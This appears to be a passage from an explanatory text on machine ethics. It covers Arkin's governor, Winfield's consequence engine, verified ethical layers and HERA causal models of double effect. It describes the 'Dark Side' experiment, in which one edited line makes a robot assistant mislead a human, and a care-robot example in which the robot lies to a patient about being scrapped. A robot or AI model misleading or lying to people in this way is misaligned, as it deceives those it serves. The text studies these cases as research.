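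The governor receives each classification with a measure of certainty, and an attack requires the certainty to reach a threshold set before the mission. Even with a high threshold, most of the people labeled as fighters can be civilians if fighters are rare. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 are fighters, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. It will correctly label 19 fighters, but it will also label 49 of the 980 civilians as fighters.

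Missing information can change the verdict, as it can in Welsh's programs. If nobody has marked the cemetery on the map, the prohibition that protected the funeral will not block the attack. Arkin acknowledges that accurate classification is a major assumption, though he expects machines to achieve it eventually.

Brutzman and colleagues accept that the naval project's method similarly depends on a robot understanding its situation well enough to recognise an imminent violation. The *can identify* link in the ontology records that a vehicle has this ability, but someone has to enter the link, and it is only as reliable as the tests that support it.

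The requirement to detect ships within 5,000 metres is a partial safeguard, because a vehicle that detects a sensor fault can abandon its task before it gets close to anyone. A ship approaching at 20 knots would take about six and a half minutes to get from 5,000 metres to 1,000 metres away, which gives the vehicle some time to move. The safeguard fails if the fault goes undetected.

The philosopher Rob Sparrow argues that it is wrong to use lethal robots because nobody can hold a robot accountable. The naval researchers agree that a robot can't be accountable, but answer that a human commander stays responsible for the orders. They conclude that commanders should give a robot only orders that they understand and that rely on tested abilities. If a vehicle lacks an ability that its maker promised, the maker may be responsible instead.

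Arkin also argues that a human remains involved "at the highest level", because commanders must define the robot's mission. But he uses "autonomous" to mean that the robot can attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission, and discusses what happens if operators can override the governor.

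Making a commander responsible gives the commander good reason to demand evidence of how often the classifier is wrong, although it does not make the classifier more accurate. The naval researchers hold that people can be liable only for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, so a commander who has never seen the classifier's error rate is in a poor position to accept responsibility for its errors.

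A human who looks at the target before each attack could catch some mistakes. The naval designers require human authorisation for lethal force, but they allow the commander to give it in advance and store it in the vehicle's memory. This is useful when the enemy is jamming communications. But if the vehicle loses contact and then mistakes a hospital ship for a warship, the person who authorised the attack may never have seen the ship.

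## Winfield's robots: simulating outcomes before acting

Arkin's governor can stop a robot from attacking a funeral, but it cannot make a robot help someone it was not ordered to help. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, wanted a robot that would give such help. In 2014 his group programmed a small wheeled robot to leave its route and intercept another robot that was about to fall into a hole.

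Winfield once thought a moral machine was impossible, as he recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025). He changed his mind after considering what it takes to stop a stranger from walking into a hole in the pavement. You need good will, but you also need to predict that the stranger will fall. Engineers already routinely tested robot code in simulators, which could make such predictions. Winfield's group built the simulator into the robot's control system and called the result a consequence engine.

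### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a loop that runs about twice a second:

1. A tracking system reports where the robot and anyone nearby are, and which way they are heading.
2. The engine takes one of the actions the robot could perform next.
3. It simulates the following ten seconds, both for the robot and for the others.
4. It scores the danger to each of them, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
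5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other action.
6. A rule compares the scores, and the engine passes the result to the robot's ordinary controller, which selects an action.

The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so it can simulate 300 seconds in each half-second, enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each.

The paper illustrates the scoring with a robot, a person walking towards a hole, and four possible actions. A low-speed collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10:

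| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| ahead | 10 | 10 |
| ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous to the person. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into her, although it would have been completely safe standing still. Winfield and colleagues note that this closely matches Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.

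In his 2025 account, Winfield describes the winning action as the one with the lowest combined score. This rule gives the same answer here, since 4 + 4 is less than 10, but the two rules can disagree. Suppose one action sends the robot into the hole and leaves the person unharmed (robot 10, person 0), while another keeps the robot safe but lets the person trip (robot 0, person 4). Under the original rule, the robot would take the first action, but under the combined score it would take the second.

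The engine runs alongside the controller and rules out bad actions, so Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* calls it a governor, the term Arkin used for his own. But Winfield's version also scores actions that the robot has no other reason to take, such as driving into someone's path.

### Robots near a hole

The group tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the engine, and robot H stood in for a human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and H could not detect it. H drove straight ahead and steered around obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

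Most of A's 30 or so actions were moves to points on a grid around the hole. The group replaced the 0-to-10 table with a formula that drew A towards its own goal and, more strongly, towards any robot in imminent danger.

| Trial | Robots standing in for humans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A avoided the hole every time |
| 2 | one | A rescued it every time |
| 3 | two | A rescued at least one in about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9% |

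The percentages for trial 3 correspond to 19 runs and 3 runs, so A rescued no robots in 14 runs. Over the whole trial, it saved 22 of the 66 robots heading for the hole.

These results are now dated, and even in 2014 they were only a proof of principle. The simulator ran on a laptop, overhead cameras told A where everything was, and A could not have responded if somebody had moved the hole. The experiments therefore tested how A chose between actions, not its perception. In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) said that the group did not claim the robot was ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept.

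### Why the robot dithered

In trial 3, the two robots started at equal distances from the hole and headed straight for it. In many runs A wavered between them until it was too late to save either. Winfield describes one run in which A could easily have reached the second robot but failed to.

The engine re-evaluates its options every half-second with no memory of its last decision, so A changes course if one rescue looks slightly more urgent now and the other does half a second later. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful rescues to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, which gave A a head start.

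Starting afresh every half-second is also useful, because real robots never move exactly as the simulator predicts, and frequent updates let A correct its course as it gets closer. To stop the dithering without losing this benefit, the designers would need to give A a way to break ties and a rule for sticking to its choice. A coin toss would break a tie, but if A tossed again at every update, it would still dither, now at random. It would have to remember the first result and switch only if the first rescue became impossible or the other became clearly better.

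Winfield and colleagues left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought people should choose such a rule for ethical rather than engineering reasons. This is sensible if the choice is between a child and an adult. But if the two in danger are identical and equally far away, rescuing one is better than rescuing neither under almost any moral theory, and choosing by coin toss treats them equally.

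The group later repeated the dilemma with Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. In *Could we make a moral machine?*, Winfield captions a clip of this experiment "our indecisive robot can save them both", but a single clip doesn't show how often the robot would save both.

### Humanoids and Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two Nao robots to test all three of Asimov's laws. One robot played the human. The other had an "ethical layer", extra software that checks the robot's options before it acts. The researchers designated one of the two tables in the arena as dangerous.

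About once a second, the layer inferred from the human's gaze which table she was walking to. It then considered up to five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points on her predicted path. For each one it simulated where everybody would end up and calculated their safety as

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance from the danger in metres. Safety is about 0.08 at the dangerous table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre.

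If the human's safety is 0.75 or less, that number is the action's whole score. If it is higher, the score is the robot's own safety, adjusted upwards for obeying an order or downwards for disobeying one. The researchers ran four experiments:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| its own goal is the dangerous table | went to the safe table instead |
| the human orders it to the dangerous table | obeyed |
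| the human walks towards the dangerous table | blocked her path, then went to its own goal |
| the same, but she has also ordered it to the other table | blocked her path, then obeyed |

The paper plots five trials of each experiment, and the robot followed the laws in all of them.

However, a single score does not always preserve the priority of the laws. Suppose the robot can obey an order only by letting the human stop 30 centimetres from the danger. Her safety and the action's score would both be 0.62. An action that kept her completely safe but disobeyed the order could score at most 0.25. The robot would therefore obey and leave her there, although the First Law is supposed to come before the Second. This problem did not show up in the four experiments.

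### An ethical layer with explicit rules

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the single number with an explicit ranking in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote the decision-making part in the beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) style. A BDI program has beliefs about its surroundings (which may be wrong), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is actively pursuing). Rules determine what it does given its beliefs and goals. Their program needed only beliefs and rules.

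The new layer works as follows:

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes some tasks, such as walking to either table.
2. A simulation module predicts the outcome of each.
3. If every proposed task would let the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept her, and the simulation module tests those too.
4. A decision module compares all the tasks and chooses the best.
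5. An "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the predictions, the beliefs and the rule that the robot used.

Arkin's governor has nothing like the third step, so it cannot invent a rescue.

Given two tasks, the decision module picks the one that keeps the human further from danger. If they tie, it picks the one that gets the robot closer to where she ordered it to go, and if they tie again, the one that keeps the robot safer. If the tasks are still tied and the human is close to danger, it picks the one with the shorter walk, because the robot might fall over on the way. If she is far from danger, it picks the one that gives the robot longer to wait at the interception point, which leaves more room for error.

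The first three comparisons have thresholds. In most of the experiments, two tasks that both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from the danger counted as equally good for her. When both options meet the threshold, this avoids the problem that tiny gains cause in Welsh's tiers, but the designers must still decide where to set the threshold.

In one test, the human walked towards the dangerous table, and the robot could go to either of two tables or to one of three points where it could intercept her. If it had gone to either table or the furthest interception point, she would have got too close to the danger. The robot chose the nearer of the other two points because it was safer for the robot. The researchers then switched on the rules about walking and waiting and reduced the danger distance to 1 metre. Those two points now counted as equally safe for the human and the robot, so the robot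 chose the one with the longer wait. It stood in her path instead of approaching from the side. The paper reports one representative trial of each experiment.

### What the model checker established

A model checker explores every possible run of a program, or of a model of it, and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Bremner and colleagues supplied their model of the decision module with every combination of beliefs and comparison results. They checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws:

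- If the robot chooses a task, no alternative is better for the human.
- If the robot chooses a task that takes it further from its ordered destination, the alternative would have put the human in more danger.
- If the robot chooses a task that is more dangerous for itself, the alternative was worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and the checker confirmed each property in under a minute. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They then assumed that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 also beats task 3. This reduced the model to about 1.7 million states, and checking each property took between 64 and 77 hours.

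The assumption mattered even more for a fourth property, that the robot eventually chooses a task. The first three properties don't guarantee this, since a robot that never chooses cannot violate them. Without the assumption, the checker soon found a counterexample, because the program selects no task when none is best. This happens, for example, if task A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers argue informally that distances in a real room cannot produce such a cycle.

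Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but the controller has already proposed two, so the robot in the experiments sometimes compared five. A pencil-and-paper argument could probably cover the additional tasks, because the comparisons work like alphabetical order, and an alphabetical list has a first item however long it is.

Other gaps are harder to close. The checker examined a model that the researchers' software extracted from the Python code, rather than the code itself. An earlier attempt to verify the wheeled robot's engine using a five-by-five grid gave very different results from the experiments. People also have to state the properties correctly. The printed formulas for the first two properties use the symbol for "better for the human" in opposite directions, though the English explanations make the meaning clear.

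The proof also does not cover the cameras, the simulator or the planner. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge of a hole, the decision module can follow all three laws and still let her fall. Bremner and colleagues accept this, and claim to show that the robot acts "for the right reasons", given what it believes.

### Who sets the harm scores?

In the table for the hole, a collision scored 4. Suppose the person is frail and could die if a robot knocks her over, so the designers score a collision at 10. All four actions then score 10 for her. The rule treats her as equally safe whichever action the robot takes, so the robot stands still or turns away and lets her fall. The designers made this moral decision when they chose the score, since the simulator and the rule have not changed.

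In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who points out that the robot is built on the assumption that consequentialism is correct. She thinks that consequences matter to some extent in any plausible moral theory, so the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration. The claim that it can choose the right action all things considered would be much stronger.

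In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie" because it behaves well only as programmed. He still classes it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, since it uses ethical rules to evaluate predicted outcomes. The BDI version fits that label better, because its rules are written out and it can log which one it used.

The harm scores also leave out what the person wants. She might be an engineer climbing into the hole to repair a pipe, in which case the robot should get out of her way. The scores also omit whether the robot intends the harm it causes, which the causal models in the next section are meant to assess.

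### When the forecast is uncertain

Winfield's engine predicts one future for each action, in which the person keeps walking in a straight line. Suppose she has noticed the hole and has a 90% chance of stopping. If the robot leaves her alone, her expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than the 4 for a collision. An engine that treats the fall as certain will make the robot run into her anyway. On these scores, the robot should intervene only if the chance of a fall is above 40%.

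Calculating expected values requires putting every good and harm on one scale, but goods such as apples and holidays are hard to compare. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) automates a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that can work without a common scale. For each possible outcome, the program checks whether the decision would still be defensible in hindsight.

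Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. The procedure recommends the coin toss. Someone who tosses the coin and wins nothing can still defend the choice, because it offered a good chance of something far better than an apple, whereas someone who took the apple has to admit to passing up that chance.

In the program, each possible outcome of an action is an argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

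- Did the first action turn out worse, by some moral principle?
- Was the first action also the worse prospect by that principle, when the agent made the decision?

The program looks for an action with no defeated outcomes. If there is none, it chooses the action whose undefeated outcomes have the highest total probability.

Kolker and colleagues tested it on an automated university library. A student has an exam in the morning, and the library's records show that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. Recommending it would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would misuse the other students' data, and there is a 5% chance that they would find out. The table gives the expected utilities for three sets of scores, followed by a test that adds an outright rule:

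| What counts | Recommend | Ignore | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| passing: +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| passing: +1, others find out: −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| passing: +1, others find out: −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |
| passing: +1, and a ban on misusing data | | | ignore |

In the first three rows, the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility. It always will when there is only one scale and no rules, because that action is never the worse prospect. In these cases the procedure adds an explanation but doesn't change the verdict. It makes more of a difference in the last row, where it combines a utility with a prohibition. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the prohibition, so none is defensible, and the program ignores the book.

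Designers can also put utilities into ranked classes, which work like Welsh's tiers and have the same drawback. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the program gives priority to the higher class however small the probability. If holidays are in a higher class than apples, a one-in-a-million chance of a holiday in Hawaii beats a certain lifetime supply of apples.

They also had to supply the outcomes and probabilities by hand. A consequence engine could generate them by simulating each action several times with different guesses about what the person will do, but with ten guesses per action, Winfield's robot could simulate only three actions instead of thirty.

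### Turning a helper into an opponent

Better predictions would also make a robot more dangerous if someone misused it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two Naos stood in an arena with two large buttons on the floor. One Nao played the human and the other its robot assistant, and only the assistant knew which button was correct.

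The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. For each action, it predicted where both of them would end up and calculated how good that was for the human (q_h) and for itself (q_e), based on their distance from the incorrect button. One line of code then turned these into a final score, q. The researchers changed that line and left the rest of the program alone:

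| Version | Final score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ethical | q = q_h | points to the correct button if the human heads for the wrong one |
| competitive | q = q_e | walks to the correct button itself, even if this blocks the human |
| aggressive | q = −q_h | points to the wrong button if the human heads for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping people and harming them require the same predictions. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, about owners or technicians who change the settings, and above all about hackers, who might turn a fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Encryption would help, but a determined hacker could steal the keys. They conclude that the risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots.

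The experiment shows that anyone who can edit the code can easily make the change, but not that a robot without an ethical layer would be safer. To avoid pedestrians, a driverless car has to predict where they will go, so a hacker could misuse those predictions even if the car had no explicit ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that explicit ethics makes an attack easier by concentrating the robot's behaviour in a few rules. That is plausible, but the same concentration let Bremner and colleagues verify the rules. Their proof covers only the version they checked, so a robot would also need a way to confirm that nobody had altered the rules.

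This danger led Winfield to change his mind again. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure. In the title of his 2025 account, he goes further and says we "probably shouldn't" make ethical robots. He writes there that no ethical robots exist in the real world and that he expects none for some years. He considers the ethics of the people who design and use robots a much more pressing concern. In 2026, he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148*.

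## Causal models that judge intended and unintended harm

Winfield's robot collides with a woman to keep her out of a hole. The robot gives the collision the same score whether the impact turns her away or the robot clips her on its way past. The doctrine of double effect treats these cases differently, because it can permit harm as a side effect that it would forbid as a means or an end. It also distinguishes Switch from Footbridge without Welsh's question about assumed risk. To apply the doctrine, a program needs a record of what causes what and what the agent intends.

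*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library for moral reasoning. A designer writes the situation as a causal model and each moral principle as a logical formula, and a model checker works out whether the formula is true in the model. The library can therefore test the same situation against several principles, and if the results conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask a person. The researchers installed HERA in IMMANUEL, a humanoid robot that discusses dilemmas with people. The library has Python and Prolog versions, which students can try in the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course.

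### What goes into the model

A causal agency model has seven parts. Here they are for the Switch case:

| Part | Contents | In Switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | available actions | throw, refrain |
| B | background facts | none needed |
| C | possible consequences | one-dies, five-die |
| F | an equation for each consequence | one-dies := throw; five-die := ¬throw |
| u | utilities | one-dies −1, five-die −5, ¬one-dies +1, ¬five-die +5 |
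| I | what the agent intends by each action | by throwing: throw, ¬five-die; by refraining: refrain |
| W | the possible combinations of actions and background facts | exactly one action is true |

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left. The 2017 paper leaves out background facts, but other versions of the model include them. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of a lamp, lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken, where the state of the bulb is a background fact. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a smart home that controls the lights when there is no daylight and the house is on fire, so switching on a light has quite different consequences from usual.

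The equations must not form a cycle, so the program can compute the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on actions and background facts.

HERA defines cause with the *but-for* test. X is a cause of Y if both are true and Y would have been false if X had been false. To check this, the program sets X to false, ignoring the equation for X, then recomputes everything that depends on X and checks whether Y becomes false.

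The variable "refrain" does not appear in any equation, so setting it to false changes nothing, and refraining never counts as a cause. HERA uses this to distinguish causing a death from letting one happen.

### Switch and Footbridge under three principles

Lindner and colleagues work through Switch but not Footbridge. A Footbridge model in their notation can keep the same utilities and intentions, with "push" in place of "throw", and differ in one equation:

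- Switch: one-dies := throw, and five-die := ¬throw.
- Footbridge: one-dies := push, and five-die := ¬one-dies.

Pulling the lever saves the five in Switch, whereas the man's death saves them in Footbridge. *Formal Ethics for Social Robots* (Bentzen, 2017) models a similar case, in which someone can stop a hacked self-driving vehicle by pushing a small car into its path. The car's destruction and its occupant's death are part of the causal chain that leads to four people surviving.

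The *utilitarian principle* permits an option if no other option has a higher total utility. The *Pareto principle* permits an option unless another dominates it, meaning the other is better in some respect and worse in none.

The *principle of double effect* permits an action if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral: u(act) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for everything it intends.
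3. The agent intends something good: u(c) > 0 for at least one thing it intends.
4. Harm is not a means: no bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The good outweighs the bad: the utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than zero.

Throwing the switch passes. The act is neutral, the agent intends only to save the five, and the total is −1 + 5 = 4. For the fourth condition, the program sets "one-dies" to false while leaving the switch thrown. The five still live, so the death is not a means of saving them. The scores and the agent's intentions are the same for pushing the man, but setting "one-dies" to false now makes "five-die" true, so the push fails the fourth condition.

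| Principle | Throw | Refrain (Switch) | Push | Refrain (Footbridge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| double effect | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |

Only the principle of double effect gives the usual answer to both cases. The Pareto principle permits every action here, because whatever the agent does, somebody dies who would otherwise have lived.

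Lindner and colleagues list refraining as "not applicable" in their table, though they also write that the principle permits it. But refraining causes nothing and has no good aim in the model, so it fails the third and fifth conditions if the program applies them literally. A robot that must always do something permissible would need a clearer answer about whether it may refrain, especially in Footbridge, where pushing is forbidden.

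The verdict under double effect also depends on giving survival a positive score. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) remark that survival could reasonably score 0, since it leaves people as they were, and that this choice does not affect their own findings, which concern the utilitarian and Pareto principles. Under double effect, however, if survival scores 0, the agent who throws the switch intends nothing with a positive utility, and the total is −1, so the principle forbids throwing it.

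There is some evidence that people are sensitive to the structures these models describe. Kuhnert and colleagues compared dilemmas like Switch with dilemmas in which the person sacrificed would have died anyway, such as shooting down a hijacked airliner before it hits a populated area. They predicted that people would find dilemmas like Switch harder, because the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflict in them, and difficulty ratings from a preliminary study supported this. But difficulty ratings do not show which action people thought was right.

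### Adding beliefs, intentions and time

In HERA, the designer enters the agent's intentions as a list. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wanted a program to derive intentions from what the agent knows and believes it ought to do. They used the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, a logic with two layers.

The lower layer, the event calculus, keeps track of time. It describes the world with *fluents*, facts that can change, such as "the trolley is on track 1", and specifies which events start or end them. The upper layer has operators for mental states and duties:

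- K(a, t, φ): agent a knows at time t that φ.
- B(a, t, φ) and I(a, t, φ): the same for believing and intending.
- O(a, t, σ, φ): in situation σ, agent a ought at time t to see to it that φ.

The duty operator is conditional on a situation, like the dyadic obligations that solved Chisholm's paradox.

Welsh treated "forbidden" as an ordinary predicate, but treating "knows" that way can lead to a contradiction. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic lets a prover replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it appears, so the detective both knows and does not know that Moe is the killer. ShadowProver, the theorem prover that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used, avoids this by replacing each statement about a mental state with a plain placeholder before passing the problem to an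 ordinary prover, which then can't make substitutions inside the statement.

Their conditions for double effect largely match HERA's. The action must not be forbidden, a test that replaces HERA's utility for the act. The net benefit, summed up to a time limit H, must exceed a threshold γ, so a designer can require the good to outweigh the harm by a wide margin. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no harm may be a means to a good effect.

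They also add a condition, missing from earlier formal versions, that the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires an action with bad effects. This would distinguish a reluctant rescuer from one who welcomes the excuse to cause harm. They do not formalise the condition because it requires reasoning about what the agent would want if things were different.

Their test for a means also differs from HERA's. The program deletes every statement that mentions the people and things involved in the harm, rather than changing one event. If the good effect then does not occur, the harm was a means. This is very close to the test Thomson considered, in which the one person vanishes just before the agent acts.

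### Two trolley scenarios in a few seconds

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated Switch and Footbridge with two people in danger instead of five. Each death scored −1, and the threshold was 0.5. They gave the agent an obligation to save the two, as experimenters do when they tell subjects to save people. The prover combined this obligation with the agent's belief that it had the obligation and its knowledge of the situation, and derived an intention to save them.

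| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| statements describing the scenario | 39 | 38 |
| simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| check whether harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| result | complies | fails |

Checking prohibitions and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios combined. Only the check on means gave different results for the two scenarios, and it distinguishes them for the same reason that Thomson's test does.

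These times are encouraging, but each scenario has only about 40 statements, and the underlying logic is undecidable. The system also cannot handle uncertainty, so it treats the man's body as certain to stop the trolley, which is probably what a real bystander would doubt most.

The time limit also affects the verdict. A later limit makes the conditions on intentions and means stricter, because they then cover more moments. It does not do the same for the condition on benefit, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord regard a later limit as a stricter version of the doctrine. In their second scenario, the man lands at position 3 on the track and the other two are at positions 4 and 5, so a limit just after the trolley hits him would count his death but not the two lives saved.

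### The doctrine of triple effect

Thomson's looping side track is a problem for this test. If the person on the loop were removed, the others would die, so double effect forbids throwing the switch, although many people think throwing it is permissible.

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to account for such cases. She distinguishes effects an agent intends, side effects it merely foresees, and effects it counts on without aiming at them. The bystander at the loop acts *because* the trolley will hit the one person, but need not act *in order to* make it do so. The doctrine permits an action that relies on a harm, as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

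Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their version of double effect "subsumes" Kamm's triple effect. Their version is stricter, so any action that passes their conditions also satisfies Kamm's, but their program still forbids throwing the switch in the loop version of the trolley problem. To permit it, a designer would have to remove the condition on means and rely on the condition that the agent intends no harm.

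That change would have a large side effect. In the simulation, pushing the man failed only the condition on means. Without that condition, the program would permit the push, because the only intention it derived for the agent was to save the two people. Kamm's doctrine can forbid the push only if the program also infers that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley intends the trolley to hit him. That inference is plausible, but the simulation had no rule for inferring intended means from a plan.

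### Building a system or checking one

A designer can use these conditions to build a robot whose decisions comply with double effect from the start. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose adding them as a separate layer that checks an existing system, much as software verification tools check other programs.

A layer that checks compliance with the doctrine of double effect needs access to the system's intentions. Suppose two self-driving cars have the same utilities and available actions, but the second has learned to like killing dogs. Both must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. Only the first car complies with the doctrine, although an observer would see no difference between them.

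Utilities alone do not reveal intentions either. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to, because they know they are unlikely to succeed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require at least a "gray box", a system that discloses its intentions and prohibitions even if the rest of it is hidden. If a system discloses nothing, a checker could ask it what it intends, but would have to trust the answer.

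These causal models could be applied to two kinds of system. A planning program already has an explicit goal, which can serve as its intention. A system that only maximises a reward would need separate goal states, and descriptions of the world detailed enough to distinguish good effects from bad ones.

The sketch for planners also defines "means" too broadly. Under its definition, one effect is a means to another if the first is a precondition of an earlier step in the plan and the second results from a later step. If a household robot bandages a cut and then makes tea, the cut counts as a means to the tea, because the cut is a precondition of the bandaging and the tea comes later. A usable checker would have to confirm that the later step depends on the earlier one.

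### How the description changes the verdict

In the Footbridge model above, the man's death saves the five. Strictly speaking, his body stops the trolley, and it would do so even if he miraculously survived. A more detailed model separates the two events:

- struck := push
- one-dies := struck
- five-die := ¬struck

If a model separates being struck from dying and gives being struck a utility of 0, double effect permits the push. Setting "one-dies" to false leaves the trolley blocked and the five alive, so the death counts as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the means that separating them seems like a trick. Bentzen's model of the hacked vehicle avoids the problem by using one variable for both the smashed car and the death.

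The rescue at the hole has the same weakness. In a model where the robot's position turns the woman away and the collision also hurts her, the pain is a side effect, and double effect permits the rescue. If the model instead has her turn away because the collision hurts, the pain is a means, and the rescue is forbidden.

Leaving out a variable can also change the answer. In one of HERA's examples, a care robot gets Mr. Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will be sent to the junkyard if he doesn't. In the model, the lie causes a false belief (−1), which leads through motivation and exercise to good health (+5). Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is a bad means to a good end. If the designer had left out the false belief and drawn an arrow straight from the lie to the motivation, the model would contain nothing bad, and double effect would permit the lie.

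The scores a designer assigns to actions can also change the verdict. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, note that a rule judging only the act itself permits pulling the lever if the pull is scored as neutral, but forbids it if the designer considers the pull bad because it amounts to killing someone. They accept that a verdict depends on how people conceptualise the situation as well as on the principle.

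One reply is to have the program output reasons for its verdicts, so that people can dispute the description. Lindner and Möllney's method extracts the smallest sets of facts sufficient for a verdict, and the facts necessary for it. IMMANUEL can output the explanation that lying is wrong because it uses a bad means, and a listener who thinks the false belief is harmless knows which entry to challenge. However, the explanation can't include a variable that the designer left out.

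Another reply is to adopt the convention that being struck by a trolley is bad in itself. With a negative score for "struck", the detailed model once again forbids the push. This works for Footbridge, but someone has to apply the convention correctly to every new case.

Lindner and Bentzen offer a more systematic approach based on Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means. Their models record which events affect which people. Someone is treated as a means if an event that affects them helps bring about the agent's goal, and as an end if at least one goal benefits them and none harms them. An act is permitted only if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. The push is forbidden however finely the designer divides the events, because being struck affects the man and the goal does not benefit him. Bumping the woman at the hole is permitted because the goal, her rescue,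 benefits her.

This rule also has odd results. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Alice's pleasure is a means to Celia's and isn't part of Bob's goal, so the program forbids the gift, even though the gift makes everyone happier. Lindner and Bentzen consider it a feature that their principle can condemn an act that harms nobody, but many readers will probably think Bob has done nothing wrong. He could also satisfy the rule by adding Alice's happiness to his goals.

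Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test also handles closeness in Footbridge, since deleting the man removes both his body and his death. The test has trouble when the same person is harmed and helped, and they admit that it becomes unintuitive when two events share an object. For example, when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient, the result depends on how the program records the benefit. If it records "the patient is well", deleting the patient deletes the benefit, so losing the leg counts as a means and the operation fails the test. If it records "the patient is not dead", the benefit still holds after the deletion because nobody is left to die, so the operation passes.

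### What counts as a cause

Another of HERA's examples is an overloaded boat. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, the other three survive. Otherwise the boat sinks and everybody drowns. Double effect permits throwing him overboard, and Lindner and colleagues trace this to the but-for test. He would have died anyway, so under that test throwing him in is not a cause of his death.

The but-for test has a well-known weakness in that it misses causes of harm that would have happened anyway. Lindner and Bentzen mention an agent who shoots a man who is about to die of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of his death, because the poison would have killed him. HERA's "do no harm" principle forbids an action only if it causes something bad, so under this test it would permit a robot to shoot anyone who had been fatally poisoned.

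The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, whose work HERA builds on, has developed definitions that handle many such cases. Under one, the program may hold other facts at their actual values while it removes the suspected cause. In the boat case, it can hold fixed the fact that the boat stays afloat. The man would then have lived without the throw, so the throw did cause his death.

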